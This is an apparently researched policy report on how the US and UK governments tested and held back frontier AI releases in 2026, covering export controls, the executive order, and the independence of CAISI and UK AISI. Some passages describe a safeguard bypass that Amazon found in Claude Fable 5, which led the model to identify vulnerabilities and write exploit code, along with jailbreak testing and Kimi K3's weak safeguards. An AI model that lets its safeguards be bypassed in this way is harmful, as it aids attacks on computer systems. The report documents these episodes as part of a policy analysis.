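The British government had no enforceable agreement, so it had to rely on persuasion, and it chose to be polite in public. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed to the recent test of GPT-6 Astra. A harsher statement might have embarrassed Anthropic, but the institute would need to test the company's next model, and ministers were also dealing with an ally that could restrict access much further.

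UK AISI could have learned something by using Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, since the public model had the same weights as Mythos 5.1. But Fable's safeguards would have blocked many of the hacking and biology tasks the testers most wanted to try. UK AISI could also have asked CAISI for its findings under the 2024 UK-US partnership, but that agreement does not oblige the US to share a developer's secrets.

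Britain can also defend itself without early access. According to the University of Surrey, the National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt. But the attacks on record had exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Organisations can fix these weaknesses without knowing anything about the next model. Early access is more useful for defending against new kinds of attack, or for improving safeguards before launch.

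Ministers could also refuse to buy from a developer that denies the institute access, though this would be hard to reconcile with their promise to keep the Google DeepMind partnership separate from purchasing. A developer facing possible export controls at home would probably worry more about those than about losing some British sales.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. British ministers have discussed a law on frontier AI since 2024. Such a law could have stopped Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to British users before it was tested. It would have had less effect on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain. Parliament would have had to make early access for UK AISI a condition of selling Anthropic's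 other products there, and Anthropic might then have had to choose between a British law and an American request.

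## How did the US government come to hold up releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI held back a third model at the request of White House offices. Neither action was based on CAISI's testing agreements. Both came within weeks of Executive Order 14409, in which Trump had described early government access to models as voluntary.

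### The shelved May draft

The administration began work on the order after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had telephoned the president and passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft.

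The leaked draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, describes a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days". ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* wrongly reported that developers "could be forced" to hand over new models 90 days before launch. Both the draft and the order Trump eventually signed had the same clause disclaiming any licence.

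The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The 90 days became 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. Commerce Secretary Lutnick became the central figure in what followed, although adding him had looked like a formality because the draft already included the director of NIST, who reports to him.

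On 26 May, when the order still seemed dead, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case, and would overreact when a dangerous model appeared. Trump revived the order a week later and gave officials 60 days to build the process, but the first crisis came ten days into that period.

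### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order the White House issued on 2 June gives most of the work to security agencies. Three officials lead it: the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the homeland security secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

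These officials had to create a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for them and for foreign governments to learn which abilities the NSA worries about. But it means a developer may not know whether its next model will qualify until it asks. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

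The benchmark covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws. But CAISI tests for biological risks under its own agreements.

The same officials also had to design the voluntary framework. A developer that suspects its new model is very good at hacking can ask the government to run the benchmark. If the NSA's director designates the model, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security and intellectual property. After that, the model goes to trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to let defenders find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need better protection.

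The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to these partners, not to the public. The order doesn't set a length for the partners' head start, so a developer that took every step could spend well over 30 days between first showing a model to the government and putting it on sale. It could also satisfy the order with a single day, because 30 is a maximum. The order doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a serious problem. The government gets information about the model and a say in who receives it early, but no right to demand changes or more time.

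A final clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using that section of the order as the basis for a licence, though officials have since treated it as a broader promise that the government will not license AI. Another part of the order leaves intact any authority that departments already have by law, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

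### The export directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. The company now needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export either model to any destination or to let any foreign national use it, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

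The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export-control system, can privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, and BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

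Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick gave that risk as the reason for the action and mentioned China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

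The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply that evening only by switching both models off for everyone, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer that verified citizenship at sign-up might have been able to keep serving Americans under the same order.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the model, but three days later another part of the US government overrode that decision because of something a private company had found.

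### How serious was the flaw?

That company was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Sacks, giving the government's side in remarks quoted by Rozenshtein, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

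Anthropic described the same finding as narrow and minor. On 12 June it said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Over the next two weeks it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

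Anthropic has the better published evidence on the severity of the flaw. Other people can repeat its test on models already on sale, whereas the government has published nothing to support the phrase "cyber weapon". But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the answer, and its comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials might reasonably worry that someone could extend a bypass that works on easy tasks to hard ones that weaker models can't do. Anthropic maintains that the technique never gave access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 special.

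It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request, because the company did not say in either of its two statements whether it had been asked to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. It did object to the principle behind the order, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps and that recalling a model over each one would stop nearly all new releases.

Politics makes the government's motives harder to determine. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to bar the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. But two weeks later the administration also restricted an OpenAI model, though by gentler means, which suggests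 it was worried about the technology as well as Anthropic.

### Lifting the order

The government eased the licence requirement in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5, the model for the general public, stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to revise the licence terms if circumstances changed, and the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

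On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, its assessment gave little support to the decision to pull the model.

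The letter in which Lutnick lifted the controls also listed promises. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. The company published a fuller version of its commitments:

- When a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners will get expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
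- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all developers.

These promises go further than the published terms of Anthropic's 2024 agreement with the US institute, which did not mention early access to safeguards or a supply of computing power. They are still promises, but the company made them while Anthropic's most advanced products were under government control.

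### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the same time. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to Altman on 24 June, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

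OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day it had planned to open the model to everyone. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making this kind of review "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it told officials who they were. But McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If Altman was right, officials went beyond the executive order, under which the developer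 and the government choose partners together.

CAISI then carried out more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

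The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This was legally correct on 9 July, because OpenAI had no letter from the Commerce Department and would have broken no published rule by launching on 26 June. But it is hard to accept as an account of how the decision was made, since OpenAI had wanted an open launch and changed its plan at the government's request.

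Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of an export order can't be the whole explanation. But by 26 June every developer had seen that an export order from the Commerce Department could take models offline within an evening.

### The unpublished framework

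The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the next day officials reviewed the text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The public has not seen the framework, although the executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

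Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, the framework covers frontier models with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of those who do. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single agency runs the review.

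Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This would reduce one weakness of earlier government tests, which sometimes examined a different version from the one the developer released. However, testers would then find problems later, when fixing them is more likely to delay the launch.

The framework leaves out models with open weights and explicitly says it doesn't restrict them after release. This gap is odd because early access is most useful when a developer can't recall the model. The practical reason is that the system depends on cooperation, and the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models have little reason to seek the US government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That doesn't explain the exemption for American open models. The Daily Signal's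 *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported within days that officials were considering changing the exemption.

People on both the left and the right criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", as quoted in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

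Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and note that the document is still changing. Chilson's distinction answers the first point fairly well, since the government could publish who reviews a model, for how long and with what right of reply without revealing any test questions. On the second point, governments often publish rules and amend them later.

Secrecy also affects competition, because the largest developers helped shape the framework and know its terms, while a smaller company that hopes to build a frontier model has to guess them. By September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups was calling for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the White House had still not released it, and it remained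 unpublished in mid-October. By then, Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which had become a practical concern after the White House asked UK AISI to wait its turn.

### Releases since September

Outsiders can't tell from a launch alone whether a model went through the framework, because the threshold is classified and a 30-day review can begin and end before the public learns that the model exists. Even a limited launch is weak evidence, since a developer may choose one for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

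There are only hints that the government held up releases in the autumn. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 while still working with the government to widen access, and the senior official who spoke to Politico in September said the policy was for every new frontier model to undergo American testing before foreign partners get it. If that is right, all of that autumn's frontier models had some kind of American review. But a policy of testing models first does not by itself give the government the power to hold them back, and the official did not describe how long the reviews took or whether any led to changes.

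### What held each release

The table lists the models whose release the government is known to have held up, and two later cases in which its role was smaller or less certain.

| Model | What happened | What held it | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | On sale 9 June, offline 12 June, back 1 July | Export directive | Tested the old and new safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With partners 9 June, offline 12 June, back for approved US organisations after 26 June | Export directive | None known beyond its work on Fable 5's safeguards |
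| GPT-5.6 | With approved partners 26 June, public 9 July | Request from two White House offices | Tested the model during the limited release |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Government access before its release in July | No known hold | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | US organisations only at launch on 1 September | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The government's power to hold up releases did not come from CAISI's agreements in any of these cases. The directive was based on export law, so Commerce could have sent the same letter to a company that had never let the government test its models. The request to OpenAI had no legal basis and did not require one.

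The agreements probably affected how the two episodes ended. CAISI had worked with both companies for nearly two years, so its staff could start testing quickly, and in both cases they tested before the government relented. A favourable result from CAISI could now help a developer persuade other officials to allow a model's release. No published evidence shows how much weight Lutnick or the White House gave to the results, and Anthropic's new classifier and promises may have mattered more.

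The executive order changes who is in charge. CAISI chooses the tests and gives the feedback under its own agreements, but the order has the NSA's director decide which models qualify, in consultation with several bodies that include CAISI's parent agency. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the May draft as an extension of CAISI's agreements with a coordinating function added, which describes the idea fairly but understates this change.

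### Is this licensing?

In a licensing system, the law forbids people to do something until an authority permits it. The export directive was a licensing requirement in this strict sense, but only for two models and only where foreigners were concerned. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes a broader criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It says the administration now decides what standards new frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, and it regards the directive as an implicit threat behind every later request.

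The best evidence for this claim is the administration's own account of June. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that the government issued the export order because the company refused. Given that account, a developer that receives the next request would know that refusing could lead to legal action, even if officials didn't say so.

The administration replies that the order is explicit, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that companies decide when to release. It can also point out that the restrictions were brief. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request since June, so nobody knows whether the government would respond with another export order. The government may have been reacting to what it saw as an emergency rather than building a system. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic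 may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done the same.

The process fell short of licensing in some ways. An applicant for a drug or aircraft licence knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can usually appeal, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no deadline by which the government had to answer. Critics fear that the government will use such loosely defined power for political ends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who, before an election, names one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's, or who clears a model from a company in which his family has invested while holding up a rival's. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that under a secret framework the public might not find out.

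Opponents of heavy regulation share some of this worry. On the day Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could extend their control to what models are allowed to say. Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Sanders was right that the order requires little, but the events of June supported Thierer's view that a lot of informal pressure could accompany it.

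In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress similarly wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

### Is access to a model an export?

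The government's strongest tool relies on export law, which may be a weak legal basis for it. Export law clearly covers shipping a controlled machine abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone inside the US releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Under this rule, an engineer who hands secret blueprints to a Canadian colleague in Texas has exported them to Canada.

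Rozenshtein considers how the rules might apply to a model. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users. The model's answers might also be covered, because the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyber-weapon might qualify. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify banning every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which was the point the two sides disputed.

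The directive went further and treated use of the model as an export. But according to Mayer Brown, BIS had held in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying code or technology. Fable 5 users send questions and get replies, but they never receive the model's weights.

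The government could answer that a model's replies do reveal something about the model. A rival can copy part of its ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues in reply that engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly leaves finished programs out. It is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should make a conversation with a model a controlled release when it doesn't do so for a finished program.

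The letter's breadth is another problem. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, so even a nurse in Norway needed an American licence to use Fable 5. The government might defend this as the only practical way to keep the model from foreign spies, who can lie about their nationality, but Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for it.

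In a letter to Lutnick published on 18 June, members of Congress said the directive appeared to be a significant new application of export controls to AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week after that. A court may well conclude that there is nothing left to decide, in which case the government could use the same power again without a judge having approved it.

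In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items that already fall under the export rules. Critics of the directive cite the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. Even if the bill becomes law, Commerce would have to show that an AI model falls under those rules.

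## How able and how independent are the testers?

UK AISI has far more money and people than CAISI, and it publishes results that developers may dislike. CAISI employs some very skilled testers, but during 2026 it lost two directors, stopped reporting on American models and moved closer to the White House. The table compares the two as of early December 2026.

| What a tester needs | CAISI | UK AISI |
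|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026; about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year, going by press reports |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | More than three times as many as CAISI |
| Steady leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | An interim director from September 2025; Henry de Zoete by September 2026 |
| Secret expertise | Specialists on loan from other agencies | Close ties to the intelligence and cybersecurity services |
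| Distance from politicians | Part of the Commerce Department; staff asked to report informally to the White House | Part of the Cabinet Office |
| Freedom to publish on American models | Halted in June 2026 | Still publishing in December 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

### Money

Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to the official statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The centre received $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Models became much more capable over those three years.

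In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put CAISI's budget, about $10 million, at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave a smaller ratio in July, almost six to one, but it also counted half of a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. That brings CAISI to about $15 million and the British institute to just under $90 million, so the two outlets roughly agree on the British budget. The $10 million for CAISI matches the official budget, but the British figure comes only from these press reports.

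CAISI may get more money. Obernolte's bill would give it $20 million a year, though he told a July hearing that it would eventually need close to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule kept the bill from going above $20 million. For fiscal 2027, a budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows a request for an extra $17 million for AI, part of it to expand CAISI. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

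OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A developer has reason to want a larger team of testers, which could finish a review sooner. The request need not make CAISI less independent as long as Congress provides the money. Public funding is one advantage both institutes have over private testers who depend on fees from the companies they assess.

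### People, computers and secrets

Most of the money goes on expertise, which is scarce. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the July hearing that the people CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government before they return to industry. CAISI has still attracted some prominent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

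The difference in staff size may already be affecting results. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have shared findings privately or in classified form, and its discovery of the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 suggests that it doesn't lack skill. But with under a third of UK AISI's staff, it has fewer people to spend weeks attacking one company's safeguards.

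The institutes need their own computing power mainly for simulated networks and for models with open weights, because a model with closed weights runs on its developer's servers even during a government test. The British government launched its institute in 2023 with a promise of priority access to national AI supercomputers. CAISI has no published computing budget. In June, Anthropic promised to set aside computing power for joint research with the US government, which would help the testers but also make them more dependent on a company they test.

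Both institutes get much of their secret knowledge from other parts of government. CAISI consults the TRAINS Taskforce, and UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The interim director UK AISI appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

UK AISI and CAISI can also work quickly together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled the weights. On average, the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot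 hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns had a conflict of interest because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But governments usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about that company, and the administration has not publicly given the conflict as its reason for removing him.

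Chris Fall took over the same month. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing those agreements, without explanation.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the instruction intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess the most powerful models.

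During the pause, CAISI (2026) still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it completed on 8 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed two weeks later. Its written results compare Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. So officials seem to have stopped CAISI from reporting on American models, which are the ones it tests under its agreements.

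Members of Congress were already asking questions by then. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He pointed out that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd wrote to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, who both work in the White House, evidently thinking that they, rather than Lutnick, could lift the pause.

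Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department did not explain why. It told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. In November Raman still held both jobs.

On 4 August a group of Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Nine days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why both directors had gone, why his department had removed the material about the testing agreements and why it had blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall as well as Burns, but the department has confirmed only a resignation.

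Khanna also asked about how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers, a subject that no longer appeared in CAISI's reports on those models. Under America's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results where appropriate. National security is a poor explanation for the omission, since anyone can ask a public chatbot about Tiananmen Square and write down the reply.

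In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, which relayed the story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would mean White House involvement began around April, before the pause in publication. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

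The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. Less than two weeks later the head of that office, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was out. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that he had no technical background and that, according to a source close to the White House, Trump supported firing him for that reason. Cairncross's policy chief, Thomas Lind, had left in October for OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests.

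### Does closeness to the White House help?

Critics fear that officials will alter or soften findings to suit the president or the technology industry. A centre inside NIST, an agency known for measurement, has some protection because its staff can say that they only report what they measured. This protection weakens when their supervisors also negotiate with the developers and decide which releases to slow down. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests had already damaged trust in its ability to oversee AI.

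Others think that a centre closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, because the current arrangement has worked badly. In June, CAISI's office seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. They might have found it harder to ignore a tester who took part in the discussions. Kratsios has also publicly supported more resources for CAISI, although the extra money has not yet arrived.

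No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But officials have removed one director for reasons that seem partly political, and have stopped the centre from reporting on American models. The Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, although the White House had finished its testing framework on 3 August. A short pause might have been justified while the government implemented the executive order and decided what to classify. So far there is more evidence for the critics' fear than for the hope of greater influence.

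The two views are compatible in principle. A government statistics office can brief ministers privately and still publish its figures on a fixed date, whatever they show. Similarly, CAISI could attend White House meetings and keep its right to publish, and a law could protect that right better than a promise. Obernolte's bill would at least give CAISI a basis in law. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, perhaps by making it a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might be reluctant to accept findings that a profitable product is dangerous.

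### UK AISI's own ties

The British institute isn't independent of politicians either. It has always been part of a ministry, and no law guarantees its budget or its right to publish. Ministers changed its name and focus in 2025 without asking Parliament. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so the same person helps run the tests and shape the policy that depends on them. Transformer regards such links as a source of influence, and notes that the institute's work feeds into other regulators and agencies. Washington may be trying to copy an arrangement that works in London, though UK AISI differs in that it has kept publishing.

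Until July 2026, the institute's parent department, DSIT, had another reason to stay on good terms with developers. It wanted their help with public services and data centres while it oversaw the institute's search for dangers in their models. There is no sign that DSIT asked the institute to hold back a finding to protect a deal, but a department that wants a company's investment is not ideally placed to supervise that company's tester.

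Many of the institute's experts come from the developers. Leung used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. Governments probably have few other places to find people who know how to train and attack a frontier model. Former employees may know where a company's weak points are, but they may also share its assumptions or hope to return. Publishing the test methods partly addresses this problem, because outsiders can then check the work.

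UK AISI's publication record is good by comparison. In spring 2026 it published scores for named American models on its hardest hacking tasks, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview at 68.6%, according to Digital Today. It has since reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outsiders, and its account of the July incident admitted that it had made mistakes. But it chooses what to release and when. Its July 2026 study of open-weight models drew on internal tests from 2025, so some results reach the public long after testing.

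### Publish, or keep access?

If a tester that relies on voluntary access publishes a harsh report, the developer may delay access to its next model, provide a less useful version or refuse access. The tester therefore has a reason to soften its wording, wait until after the launch to publish or leave out the worst findings. Publishing nothing avoids this problem, but then outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good.

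The risk is smaller when several testers report similar results, because a developer gains little by punishing one of them. It almost disappears when a model's weights are public, since testers no longer need permission. Both institutes have reported in detail on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, while CAISI has been silent about models that it can test properly only with a developer's help. But the instruction to stop reportedly came from the administration, and there is no evidence that developers asked for it.

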